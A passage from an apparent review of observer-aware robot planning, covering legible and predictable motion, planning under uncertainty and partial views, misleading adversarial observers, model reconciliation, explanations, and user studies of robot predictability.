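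In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible motion reduced their effort on the joystick by 27% but lengthened the task by 12%, from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds. For someone with a motor impairment, the reduced effort may well be worth the extra time.

The accuracy figures are hard to interpret because participants knew their own goal. Someone who felt that the robot was helping could have named that goal without reading anything specific from the movement. Trials in which the robot confidently inferred the wrong object would show whether participants were reading the movement or just naming their own goal, but Liu and colleagues did not test such cases directly. They warn that legible motion might make the robot's mistake easier to notice but harder to override, since a confident robot leaves the user with less control.

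## Uncertain outcomes, limited views and several observers

Most of the planners described so far use actions whose outcomes are certain, and most of their observers see every action. In an ordinary building, however, a door may be locked, a wheel may slip, and a wall may hide the robot for half of its trip.

### From plans to policies

Suppose the parcel robot passes ten doors. Each is open 80% of the time, independently of the others, and the robot takes a detour whenever it finds one shut. A fixed list of actions would fail at the first shut door, so the robot needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. An observer who knows the policy and can see each door as the robot reaches it will predict every move correctly. But if they have to guess the whole sequence in advance, their best guess is that all ten doors will be open, which is right only 11% of the time. A measure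 like t-predictability would count the wrong guesses against the robot, even though they result from uncertainty about the doors.

In *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity*, Miura and Zilberstein (2021) point out another problem. To compute t-predictability in their framework, a planner would need a separate hypothesis for every possible sequence.

### Planning for what the observer will believe

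The standard model for decisions with uncertain outcomes is the Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in them, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The planner looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Miura and Zilberstein's observer-aware version makes the reward depend on what the observer believes. The designer lists the hypotheses the observer might hold about the planner, such as its possible goals, and specifies how the observer's beliefs change with everything seen so far. In most of their examples, the beliefs follow Bayes' rule and a Boltzmann model of single actions, as in the maze experiments by Baker and colleagues. By changing the reward, the designer can produce several kinds of behaviour:

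| Behaviour | What the planner gets rewarded for |
|---|---|
| Legible | The observer's beliefs are close to certainty about the real goal |
| Explicable | The observer thinks it unlikely that the planner is acting at random |
| Showing an ability | The observer believes the planner can do a certain task |
| Suggesting a false goal | The observer believes in the false goal |
| Hiding the goal | The observer remains unsure which goal is real |

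One example is a self-driving car approaching a crosswalk, where a pedestrian wonders whether the car has noticed them. The most legible policy for a car that has noticed is to brake immediately until it stops, even though braking later would be more efficient. In a second version, the pedestrian is far enough away that the car doesn't need to stop according to its model of the scene, but the pedestrian doesn't know this. The most legible policy is then to speed up before the crosswalk, which would be wasteful if the car had to stop soon afterwards.

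The framework assumes that the observer only watches, sees every state and action, and reasons in a way the planner knows. The crosswalk example doesn't fully fit the first assumption because the pedestrian is also walking, so Miura and Zilberstein model a pedestrian who takes no account of what the car does.

Even with these assumptions, the problem is hard to solve because the reward depends on the observer's beliefs, which depend on the whole history. The usual methods for Markov decision processes therefore don't apply. Miura and Zilberstein prove that finding the best policy over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete when the observer uses Bayes' rule, and every known exact method for such problems can take exponential time. In their experiments, an exact search failed to solve some small problems within limits of one hour and 2 gigabytes of memory. A method that samples possible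 futures found better policies than ordinary planning in every problem but one, where the ordinary policy was already the best. In *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs*, Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein (2024) later developed faster approximate methods that divide the range of possible beliefs into a grid.

### Betting on the next step

Predictability becomes much easier to compute if the observer has to guess only one step at a time. In *How to Exhibit More Predictable Behaviors*, Lepers, Thomas and colleagues (2024) imagine an observer who knows the goal and bets on the planner's next action at every step. The observer picks the action their model makes most likely, and chooses at random if several are tied. The planner's reward for an action is the probability that the observer bet on it, minus 1:

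$$\text{reward}(s, a) = \text{pred}(a \mid s) - 1$$

If k actions are tied for most likely in state s, pred is 1/k for each of them and 0 for all others. The planner's penalty is therefore 0 when the observer guesses correctly, 1 when the guess is wrong, and 0.5 when the action taken is one of two tied for most likely. The total penalty over the trip is the expected number of wrong guesses. Because the observer's guess depends only on the current state, the planner can solve this as an ordinary Markov decision process.

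In the three-room example, this score leads to a different choice from 1-predictability. The observer first guesses room 1. If the robot goes there, the observer guesses room 2 next, because that completion is 0.2 minutes shorter than the other. The shortest order, 1-2-3, so gets a perfect score, although the observer gave room 2 a probability of only 0.55. With the order 3-2-1, the observer guesses wrong once, because they don't expect the robot to start with room 3. If only the guesses after the first room count, the two orders tie, even though the observer gives the rest of 3-2-1 a much higher probability, 0.90.

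The bet makes the score very sensitive to small differences. If the two completions after room 1 took the same time, the penalty would jump from 0 to 0.5. Few people would notice a difference of 12 seconds, let alone rely on it for every guess. A designer could avoid the jump by making the penalty 1 minus the probability of the actual next action. After the first room, the penalty would then be 0.45 for 1-2-3 and 0.10 for 3-2-1.

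The observer can also bet on the next state instead of the next action. When each action has only one possible outcome, the two bets are usually equivalent. They differ in a maze where one corridor has slippery cells, in which the robot has an even chance of sliding two cells instead of one. The robot takes the same average time through the slippery corridor as through a dry one. A planner scored on actions has no preference, since either corridor offers only one sensible move at each point. A planner scored on states takes the dry corridor, even though the observer doesn't expect it to, because nobody can predict where the robot will be after a slide.

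### Seven mazes and 20 people

Lepers and colleagues tested next-action predictability in mazes made of corridors and empty rooms. Prediction fails in the rooms. A robot that has to go four cells across a room and four cells down has 70 shortest paths, and both directions are equally good until it reaches a wall that leads to the exit. If it picks between them at random, it makes 5.8 moves on average before reaching such a wall, and an observer guesses 2.9 of them wrong. If it goes straight to one of those walls and follows it, it reaches the wall in four moves, and the observer guesses two of them wrong on average. The predictable planner went straight to a wall when it crossed a room, and sometimes took a longer corridor to avoid a room altogether.

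Twenty people then watched robots in seven mazes and pressed an arrow key to predict each move. The robots used three policies. The random policy chose at random among the best moves, the habitual policy broke ties with a fixed preference for some directions over others, and the predictable policy minimised the expected number of wrong guesses. The table combines the results for the five small mazes and excludes one participant who responded very slowly.

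| Maze | Policy | Moves | Wrong guesses expected by the model | Wrong guesses people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small mazes | Random | 74 | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| Five small mazes | Habitual | 74 | 10.8 | 4.6 |
| Five small mazes | Predictable | 76 | 9.5 | 6.2 |
| Largest maze | Random | 84 | 10.5 | 12.8 |
| Largest maze | Habitual | 84 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Largest maze | Predictable | 86 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
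| Seventh maze | Random | 29 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Seventh maze | Habitual | 29 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Seventh maze | Predictable | 29 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

In the largest maze, which had many small rooms, the predictable robot made two extra moves and saved people about eight wrong guesses compared with the habitual one. People also responded faster, taking 310 milliseconds per move instead of 437.

In the small mazes, people made fewer mistakes with the habitual robot than with the predictable one. They quickly learned which way it turned, whereas in the observer model they would keep guessing at random between tied moves. A fixed habit adds no distance, so it may be all a designer needs in a simple layout. This supports rewarding regular behaviour, as Jarne Ornia and colleagues do. Lepers and colleagues suggest a better model, in which the observer infers the robot's habits while watching.

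The mistakes show two other gaps in the model. People were more likely to guess wrong when the predictable robot changed direction, as if they expected it to keep going straight. After a surprising move, they often got the next one wrong too, even when only one sensible move remained. Some participants said they had been planning several guesses ahead and couldn't correct them in time. So one surprise can cause more than the single error the model counts. Participants often found the predictable robot's first choice surprising, but 11 of the 19 who gave a full ranking still ranked that robot the easiest to anticipate.

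### When the observer sees only part of the scene

In 2025, Lepers and colleagues extended the observer-aware framework to observers with a limited view. The observer now receives only an observation that depends on the robot's state, such as "the robot is in the doorway" or "no robot in sight". The planner has access to these observations and can compute what the observer believes.

The observer updates a probability for each possible state in two steps. They first imagine the robot taking one more action according to their model of it, and then give more weight to the states that fit what they see. If b(s) is the old probability of state s and o is the new observation, the new probability of state s′ is:

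$$b'(s') \propto \sum_{s,\,a} O(o \mid a, s') \; T(s' \mid s, a) \; \pi_{\text{obs}}(a \mid s) \; b(s)$$

Here π_obs is how the observer thinks the robot chooses its actions, T gives the probability of each outcome, and O gives the probability of the observation. The observer can use these beliefs about where the robot is to form beliefs about its goal or next action.

An observer can also learn from seeing nothing. Suppose a robot goes behind a partition and is equally likely to leave by the left or the right, and the left route passes a window. If the observer sees no robot at the window by the time it should have passed, they know it went right. If they would notice a passing robot only half the time, seeing none lowers the probability that it went left from a half to a third.

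In one test maze, the robot was heading for the leftmost of three goals, and the observer could see only a single row of cells. The legible planner steered the robot away from the visible cell straight ahead, which would have suggested the middle goal, and sent it to the leftmost visible cell. The robot returned to that cell several times before moving on, because each appearance made the observer more certain of the goal. This repetition would probably look odd to a person. In another maze, the observer noticed the robot in visible cells only half the time, and the planner chose a longer path through more visible cells.

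In the maze used to test predictability, the observer knew the goal but could see only three cells, including the goal. When the observer had to guess the robot's next action, the best policy took the robot through a visible cell early, so the observer knew which way it had gone, even though the robot then had to cross an empty room. This policy's combined penalty for wrong guesses and movement was 1.61, compared with 3.41 for a planner that only took the shortest route. The movement part was about the same for both, so nearly all the improvement came from better guesses.

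Lepers and colleagues adapted a solver called heuristic search value iteration to find these policies. It keeps an upper and a lower limit on the best achievable score, explores the situations where the two are furthest apart, and stops when the gap is small enough. They allowed it an hour per problem. The gap generally narrowed faster when the starting limits came from the ordinary planning problem than when they were very loose. The solver finished much sooner on the predictability problems than on the legibility and explicability problems, perhaps because the predictability maze had fewer open spaces. All the mazes were small. The theoretical difficulty is the same as for Miura and Zilberstein's framework.

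### A planner that never finishes

A planner rewarded only when an observer guesses its actions correctly may have no incentive to finish its task. In the maze just described, the planner without a movement cost sent the robot to a cell where "down" had no effect and chose "down" forever. The observer, who couldn't see the robot, thought it was somewhere else and kept predicting "down". The planner therefore got a perfect score even though the robot never reached its destination.

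A smaller example from the 2024 paper shows how this can happen even when the observer sees everything. A robot has two actions. One reaches the goal with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the robot in place, and the other always leaves it in place. The observer expects the robot to try for the goal, but because each try usually fails, they predict that it will stay in place. If the robot keeps trying, the observer makes exactly one wrong guess, when it succeeds, whereas they make none if it never tries.

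Bets on actions don't have this problem when the observer has a full view and expects the robot to finish. A robot that goes in circles must pass up an action the observer expects at some point on every lap, and it is penalized each time. A limited view removes this protection because the observer may not know that the robot is going in circles.

The repair is to add a cost for every step until the task is done:

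$$R' = R_{\text{pred}} + \lambda R_{\text{task}}, \qquad \lambda > 0$$

If R_task stays below some fixed negative number until the planner reaches its goal, and the planner doesn't discount the future, never finishing carries an infinite penalty. Even a tiny λ is then enough to make the planner finish if it can. With a discount, λ has to be large enough. Lepers and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.01 per ordinary move, so moving back and forth forever would add up to a penalty of 1, the same as one wrong guess now. A planner that expected several wrong guesses on the way to its goal could still choose to wander if people guessed its wandering correctly. In their maze, each wall hit carried a penalty of 1, and the robot did reach its goal with the combined reward.

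### Several observers with different views

A robot in a public place may have many observers, some of whom may be people who shouldn't learn where it is going. *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a truck that has to deliver two of four packages. Two of the packages are at factory A and two are at factory B, so six pairs are possible. A friendly observer can tell from barcodes which factory a package comes from, but an adversary can't tell the packages apart.

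If the truck loads both packages from A, the friendly observer knows which pair it is delivering, while all six pairs remain possible for the adversary. If it loads one from each factory, four pairs remain possible for the friendly observer and six for the adversary. Kulkarni and colleagues score a plan by the difference in the number of goals that remain possible for the two observers, divided by the largest possible difference. The first plan scores (6 − 1)/5 = 1, and the second scores (6 − 4)/5 = 0.4. Without the barcodes, the same goals would remain possible for both observers, and every plan would score 0.

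Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories*, apply the idea to robot motion. Each observer sees one region of a flat space and has a weight between −1, for an adversary, and 1, for a friend. Their program, DUBIOUS, uses Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score but calculates it separately for each observer from the part of the path that the observer can see. A good path has a high total of:

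$$\sum_{\text{friends}} w \times \text{legibility} \; + \sum_{\text{adversaries}} |w| \times (1 - \text{legibility})$$

The program starts with a straight line and repeatedly tries random variations. To deal with an adversary, it can send the robot towards a decoy goal while in view or keep it out of view. When the only observer was a friend who could see part of the space, the path that would be most legible to someone who saw everything curved out of the friend's view, so even a straight line was more informative to the friend. DUBIOUS kept the robot in view but scored only slightly higher for legibility than the straight line (0.452 compared with 0.440).

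The next table gives the legibility scores in three scenes with one friend and one adversary.

| Scene | Path | Legibility to friend | Legibility to adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views partly overlap, weights 1 and −1 | Straight | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Views partly overlap, weights 1 and −1 | Decoy | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Views partly overlap, weights 1 and −1 | Avoidance | 0.54 | 0 |
| Friend's view inside adversary's, weights 1 and −0.25 | Straight | 0.43 | 0.44 |
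| Friend's view inside adversary's, weights 1 and −0.25 | Decoy | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Adversary's view inside friend's, weights 0.25 and −1 | Straight | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Adversary's view inside friend's, weights 0.25 and −1 | Decoy | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the observers' views only partly overlapped, the robot could show its goal to the friend and then go around the area the adversary could see. When one view lay inside the other, the robot could not inform one observer without informing the other, and both scores fell by nearly the same amount.

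Two observers who see the same path and reason in the same way will reach the same beliefs, whatever the robot does, so the planner has to favour the observer with the larger weight. In the second scene that is the friend, so the robot should have moved legibly, but DUBIOUS moved it slightly towards the decoy. By the formula above, this path had a total of 0.54, worse than the 0.57 for a straight line. The program rewards belief in the decoy instead of doubt about the real goal, so it optimises a different formula from the one that defines the problem, which may explain the result. In the third scene, where the adversary mattered more, the total rose from 0.68 to 0.72.

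To inform a friend but not an adversary who has the same view, a designer has to give the friend something the adversary lacks. Kulkarni and colleagues mention signals that only allies understand. For the parcel robot, sending a message to the recipient's phone would be simpler than trying to inform the recipient through any choice of route.

Yammanuru and colleagues tested only simulated observers, who stood still in a space without obstacles. The planned paths also became more extreme the longer the program ran. A natural remedy would be to limit the path's cost, as Dragan and Srinivasa did.

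### Hiding the goal

A robot carrying cash or medicines may have good reason to hide its destination from onlookers, either by suggesting a false goal or by keeping several goals plausible. Miura and Zilberstein note that a planner rewarded only for keeping the observer unsure could succeed by doing nothing, so it also needs a reward for the task, as the predictable planner does. In *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021) present a method that lets the designer adjust how the agent deceives while guaranteeing a minimum probability of meeting requirements such as reaching the goal. They evaluated it in user studies and with real travel times from Manhattan streets.

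These methods usually assume an unsuspecting observer. An observer who knows that the robot is trying to mislead them may treat a move towards one goal as evidence that it is heading for the other. Observers can also become suspicious with experience. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which fixed methods of concealment lost much of their effect once the observer could learn from earlier trips.

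## Changing the plan or explaining it

Even an observer with a clear view of a robot can guess its next steps wrongly if they are mistaken about what it can do or what lies ahead of it. *Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from search and rescue. A robot has to cross a damaged building while a commander outside follows its progress on an old map. The robot's best route goes through a passage near the start that the commander wrongly thinks is blocked by fire. The commander also thinks the last stretch of the obvious route is open, but the robot can't get through it.

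The planner has four options:

- **Conform.** Both maps show a passage full of rubble that the robot could clear, at a high cost. The commander would at least accept that this route is possible.
- **Explain.** The robot keeps its best route and corrects the commander's two mistakes.
- **Announce.** The robot keeps its best route and lists the points it will pass. The commander can then predict every move, but thinks the robot is about to drive into a fire.
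- **Combine.** The robot corrects some of the mistakes and accepts a smaller detour for the rest.

### Finding the smallest correction

Model reconciliation means explaining a plan by correcting the observer's beliefs about the planner until the plan makes sense. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, showed how a program can find the corrections when it has both the robot's model and the observer's model in PDDL:

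1. The program breaks each model into single facts, such as what is true at the start, what the goal requires, and the preconditions, effects and cost of each action.
2. It compares the two lists. Any fact that appears on only one of them is a possible correction.
3. It tries single corrections to the observer's model, then pairs, then larger sets. After each change, it runs a planner to find the best plan in the corrected model.
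4. It stops when the robot's plan costs no more than that best plan.

Their example is Fetch, a one-armed robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick up the block, tuck in the arm, drive and put the block down. The observer expects the same plan without the tucking. The observer's model of the robot is missing three facts: driving requires a tucked arm, driving requires a lowered torso, and tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The program needs to explain only the first. Once the observer knows that the arm must be tucked before driving, the robot's plan is the shortest one they can think of.

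This explanation can stop working if the observer learns more. If they later find out that the torso must be lowered too, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, they will expect a separate crouching step, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a second kind of explanation that no later correction can undo. For Fetch, this explanation is that driving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it.

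The longer explanation lasts, but it leaves the next step harder to guess. The observer still doesn't know that the arm must be tucked, so after the robot picks up the block, they see two equally short ways to finish, tucking in the arm or just crouching. If all actions count the same, they will guess correctly only half the time, whereas the one-fact explanation would have led them to expect tucking. Model reconciliation stops when the observer would consider the robot's plan one of the best, which makes it explicable but not necessarily predictable. A designer who cares about prediction could keep adding corrections until the observer model gives the robot's next steps a high enough probability.

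Chakraborti and colleagues tested how short explanations could be by randomly deleting preconditions and effects from an observer's model of standard planning problems. In the blocks and rover problems, the observer's model had ten errors, and correcting one to three of them was enough to explain the plan. In logistics, the program had to correct four or all five of the errors, so searching for a smaller set barely shortened the explanation. The search can be slow, because ten errors can be combined in 1,024 ways. On a 2017 computer, the blocks problems took between 2 and 19 seconds with three errors, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours with ten.

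The program can use only corrections that bring the observer's model closer to the robot's. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, a planner could justify its plan with falsehoods. They assume that the planner knows the observer's model and the observer can work out the best plan as well as the planner can.

*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) uses a language model to infer, from a user's question, which of their beliefs differ from the robot's. The robot can then explain, for example, that an object is not where the user thought it was. The method does not assume that the robot already knows what the user believes, because people don't want to describe all their beliefs to a household robot. But it works only after the user has noticed something odd and asked about it.

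### How people write and use corrections

In an empirical follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people explain plans this way. They gave 22 students the true map of a building, a route through it and a teammate's outdated map. The students had to correct the teammate's map until the route would look both possible and optimal. Twelve students could write as much as they liked, and most of their explanations listed every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and they mostly gave the smallest sufficient set of corrections.

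The students were more convinced that such corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Some wrote comments comparing the route, or its cost, with an alternative the teammate might have preferred. With only a list of corrected facts, the teammate would have to make that comparison alone.

In a second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw 12 maps with a route on each and had to decide whether the route was the best one or just a workable one. They could ask for an explanation, which appeared as corrections to their map. People who asked usually got the right answer, and most found the explanations helpful and easy to understand. However, everyone could ask for them, so we can't tell how many people would have been right without them. The participants also judged complete routes and didn't have to predict anything.

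### Weighing detours against messages

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let the planner choose the plan and the explanation together. It looks for a plan π and a set of corrections E that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$|E| + \alpha \times [\,C(\pi) - C^*\,]$$

|E| is the number of corrections, C(π) is the cost of the plan to the robot, and C* is the cost of the robot's best plan. The plan must also be optimal in the observer's model after the corrections. When α is zero, the planner picks whichever plan needs the fewest corrections, whatever it costs. When α is large, it picks the robot's best plan and explains it.

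Suppose a hospital robot fetches supplies, and a nurse expects it to take a 14-minute route. If the nurse knew a door on the way now opens automatically, they would expect an 11.5-minute route. If they also knew the robot can call the goods lift, they would expect the best route, which uses both the door and the lift and takes 10 minutes. Communicating each fact takes c minutes, including the nurse's time.

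| Facts sent | Route | Total cost | Best choice when |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 minutes | 14 | c is above 2.5 |
| The door | 11.5 minutes | 11.5 + c | c is between 1.5 and 2.5 |
| The door and the lift | 10 minutes | 10 + 2c | c is below 1.5 |

Each threshold is the number of minutes that an extra fact saves. The fact about the door saves 2.5 minutes, and adding the fact about the lift saves another 1.5. Setting α to 1/c in the formula gives the same choices. If c is 2, for instance, the three totals are 14, 13.5 and 14, so the robot should mention only the door.

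The savings in the second map study followed a similar pattern. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed an average of 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans averaged 8.5 with one correction, and the plans people expected averaged 16 with none. These averages come from different sets of maps, so they are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a single correction can avoid most of the extra cost.

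Sometimes the robot can't avoid explaining. In a demonstration by Chakraborti and colleagues, a robot had to photograph something in a collapsed building, and rubble blocked the route the commander expected. The robot could clear a different passage and send one correction, that the expected route was blocked. Or it could take a more efficient route through a newly opened gap and send three corrections. The parcel robot is in the same position at the ramp.

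#### When the same person watches again

The formula covers a single trip, but a person who learns that the door opens automatically may remember it on later trips. If the nurse watches n trips and forgets nothing, each fact saves the same number of minutes on every trip, and the robot has to explain it only once. The thresholds in the table are then n times as high. If each fact takes 4 minutes to explain, the robot should conform for a single trip. Over ten trips, conforming takes 140 minutes, explaining the door takes 119, and explaining both facts takes 108.

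The robot could also announce its route before each trip. If an announcement takes 1 minute, the best route takes 11 minutes per trip, and the nurse can follow it without learning anything about doors or lifts. Announcing takes less total time than explaining both facts if the robot makes up to seven trips, and more if it makes nine or more. In a lobby where most observers are new, the robot would have to keep repeating its explanations as well, unless the designer put them on a sign.

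Counting messages is a crude way to measure the burden on people. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that there can be several smallest explanations and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory, so it calls for research on how to choose among them. People also differ in how much explanation they want. In the second map study, participants fell into two groups, one much keener on asking for explanations than the other. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest learning α for each person.

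#### Messages as part of the plan

Sreedharan and colleagues treat a message as one more action in the plan. Its cost is the cost of communicating, and its effect is to change what the observer believes. An ordinary planner can then decide which messages to send and when. In theory this is no harder than classical planning, because both problems belong to the same complexity class.

Ordinary actions can change beliefs too. If the rescue robot drives safely through the passage where the commander thinks there is a fire, the commander learns that the passage is clear. Some of the students who wrote explanations relied on this. They didn't mention that an obstacle was gone, because their teammate would realise it once the robot had got past. The robot then doesn't have to send a message, but the commander learns that the passage is clear too late to predict that the robot will drive through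 it.

The basic method requires only that the observer believes each step is possible. The rescue robot can therefore clear the rubble without sending a message, even though the commander thinks a better route is open and expects the robot to take it. To make the plan predictable as well, a designer would need to add the stricter condition that the observer believes the plan is the best one available.

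### Telling people what comes next or telling them why

A visitor who hears "I'm going to A by way of C and B" can predict every corridor the parcel robot will take on this trip. If they hear "My wheels can't climb ramps", they have to work out the route themselves, but they can use the same fact to predict its route tomorrow or in another building. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) makes a similar point that people use explanations in general later as well as on the spot.

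Knowing a planner's reasons isn't always enough to predict its next step. The parcel robot has no reason to go round the square one way rather than the other, so people can predict its route only if it announces its choice or sticks to a habit.

Displaying a robot's planned motion is one way to announce its plan. Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, asked 32 people to judge whether 14 arm movements would hit blocks on a table. In one condition, participants watched the real arm move and pressed a button to stop it if they expected a collision. In another, they saw the planned movement on a monitor. In the third, they wore a headset that showed the planned movement over the real table.

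People judged 60% of the movements correctly with no display, 66% with the monitor and 76% with the headset. Even when the headset showed them the whole movement, they got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The headset was significantly better than both the monitor and no display, but the monitor was not significantly better than no display. Participants also answered 62% faster with the headset than with the monitor. They always did the task without a display first, so practice may have improved their later scores. Practice doesn't explain the difference between the monitor and the headset, because the order of those two alternated.

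Showing people more about a robot doesn't necessarily help them predict what it will do. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026), 13 of 15 people using augmented reality knew where the robot was in relation to them, compared with 7 of 15 using a mobile display. But the study found no reliable improvement in how well the augmented reality group understood what was happening or anticipated what would happen next.

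The step a robot mentions first can also matter. In a study in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, participants imagined meeting a robot in a warehouse corridor and asking about its plan. The robot listed its steps one at a time, and participants could guess the robot's goal after each one. Across 12 scenarios, putting the most informative steps first worked well. If a listener may walk away after one sentence, the robot should therefore start with the step that rules out the most alternatives, even if that step comes last in the plan.

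Most comparisons of "what" and "why" messages come from driving. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) describes a study by Koo and colleagues in which messages that described only what the car was doing, such as "The car is braking", led to poor driving. *When2Talk* (2026) cites evidence that explaining why a car acts can improve understanding and trust compared with describing its actions alone.

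In *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) measured what people could do after hearing each kind of message. They had 41 novices drive a simulated racetrack, watch an automated car drive it, and then drive it again. One group heard no commentary. Another heard instructions about where to go, such as "move the car to the left edge of the track". A third group also heard reasons, for example that moving left widens the next turn and preserves momentum. The last group heard the same reasons but saw the ideal path drawn on the track instead of hearing the instructions.

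The table compares how much each group improved with the improvement in the group that got no commentary.

| Commentary | Closeness to the ideal path | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken instructions | Better by about 0.3 metres | Top speed rose by 9 mph less |
| Spoken instructions and reasons | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Path on the track and spoken reasons | Better by about 0.3 metres | No significant difference |

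People who heard only where to go seem to have concentrated on position and neglected speed. One said they couldn't generalise without knowing why the car moved as it did. The reasons helped only when the path was visible, and Kaufman and colleagues suspect that hearing both instructions and reasons overloaded people. Each group had only 10 or 11 people, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

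The racetrack results don't show whether reasons help people predict later plans. Participants drove the same track again, which doesn't test whether they could apply the reasons elsewhere. They were also learning to drive the car themselves rather than to predict how it would drive. A direct test would give some people a robot's route and others the reason for it, then ask both groups to predict its route to a new destination.

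### Predictable plans that still need explaining

If a robot does what people expect, they have little reason to ask about it. They may still need an explanation, because people can predict a plan correctly without knowing the reasons for it. Someone who has watched the parcel robot take the long way to A every morning will expect it to do so again. If a builder replaces the ramp with a level floor, that person will still expect the long way, while someone who knows about the wheels will expect the robot to switch to the direct route.

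People can also predict a plan correctly while being wrong about its goal. Chakraborti and colleagues point out in their taxonomy that a robot may achieve the expected goal in the course of doing something else. A robot that delivers the post to every office might also be recording which offices are empty. The staff would predict its route perfectly and have no reason to ask what else it was doing, although many would want to know.

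A planner that does what people expect can leave their dangerous mistakes uncorrected. If the rescue robot clears the rubble without comment, the commander will still believe that there is a fire in the passage near the start and that the last stretch of the obvious route is open, and may send a rescue team the wrong way. The planner's formula penalizes the detour and the messages, but it doesn't account for what the commander might do with a false map.

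People also sometimes want an explanation of a plan that looks right. In the second map study, participants asked for one about a third of the time when the route was optimal on their own map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route. A right answer added 50 points, a wrong one took off 20, and asking for an explanation took off 5, so asking was worthwhile for anyone who thought it would raise their chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. The participants also knew that their map might be out of date. Fewer people would probably ask outside a game, but a designer should still let them.

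### Explaining when the observer is surprised

A robot that explains everything soon annoys people. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites driving studies in which constant explanations could overload drivers, and passengers preferred explanations in risky situations to constant ones. Drivers also preferred to hear an explanation just before the car acted rather than afterwards. An explanation can help people predict an action only if it comes beforehand, so the robot has to anticipate which of its actions will surprise them.

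In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) studied when people want an explanation and what it should contain. In one of their examples, a user asks a kitchen robot to put the used cups in the dishwasher. The robot is near the cups, but it first goes to open the dishwasher because it can't open the door while holding anything.

Thirty-three people read scenarios of this kind, rated their surprise from 1 to 5 and said whether they wanted an explanation. Each extra point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting one by 3.3, which would raise a 50% chance to about 77%. The 120 answers included several from each person, so the uncertainty is probably wider than the reported range of 1.9 to 5.6.

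Participants also rated how useful six kinds of explanation were, again from 1 to 5:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| The surprising action | 1.53 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The key reasons for the action | 4.38 |
| The key reasons and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| A long list of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| A long list of the robot's current intentions | 3.34 |

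The two lowest scores are not evidence against announcing plans, because participants had already read what the robot did and what its task was, so repeating it added nothing. If they had heard "I'll open the dishwasher first" before the robot moved, they might not have been surprised. The other scores suggest that people want the few facts that explain the odd step, much like the smallest explanation in model reconciliation.

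Wang and colleagues turned these findings into a simple rule. For each action, the robot keeps a list of the actions the user expects next. Before it does something that isn't on the list, it gives the key reasons and adds the action to the list, so it won't explain the same sequence again. The robot can keep separate lists for each user. The team implemented the rule for a simulated household robot but did not test it with users.

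The rule is easy to build, but it checks only pairs of actions. Suppose the parcel robot explains once why it turns left out of the mail room, then a week later turns left for a different reason, such as a wet floor on its usual route. The turn is already on the list, so the robot doesn't explain it, even if the person is as puzzled as before.

A planner with an observer model could check for surprise more flexibly. Before the parcel robot leaves the mail room, the planner can predict that the long route will surprise a visitor who expects the robot to use the ramp, and the robot can mention its wheels then. A visitor who already knows about the wheels will expect the long route, so the robot can stay quiet. This check depends on the observer model being right, so it will miss surprises caused by beliefs the designer never considered. People still need a way to ask the robot about those surprises.

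## Testing predictions with human participants

An observer model is only an estimate of what people expect. A designer can check it by stopping the robot partway through a plan, asking people what the robot will do next, and comparing their answers with what it does.

### Setting up the test

Suppose the parcel robot now serves five offices, and its designer wants to know whether people anticipate its actions better with a 1-predictable planner than with one that always takes the shortest route. Participants should start with the same knowledge as the people who will meet the robot. They need the floor plan and the list of parcels, because predictability is defined for an observer who knows the goal. The designer should also tell them that the robot can't climb the ramp if it will work among regular staff, but not if it will mostly meet visitors.

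Each participant watches the robot make its first delivery. The designer then stops the robot and asks the participant to predict the order of the other four. Everyone sees both planners on the same floor plans, in an order that varies from person to person, so that neither practice nor an easy layout favours one planner.

The robot should stop at the point where a real observer would have to act. If people need to clear their desks before the second delivery, they will have seen only one delivery by then, so asking participants to predict after three would be too late to be informative.

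The designer also has to decide whether to show participants the rest of the route after they answer. Seeing it lets them learn how the planner tends to choose routes, which suits tests of a robot that the same staff will see every day. Withholding it suits tests of a robot in a lobby, because participants' answers remain first impressions.

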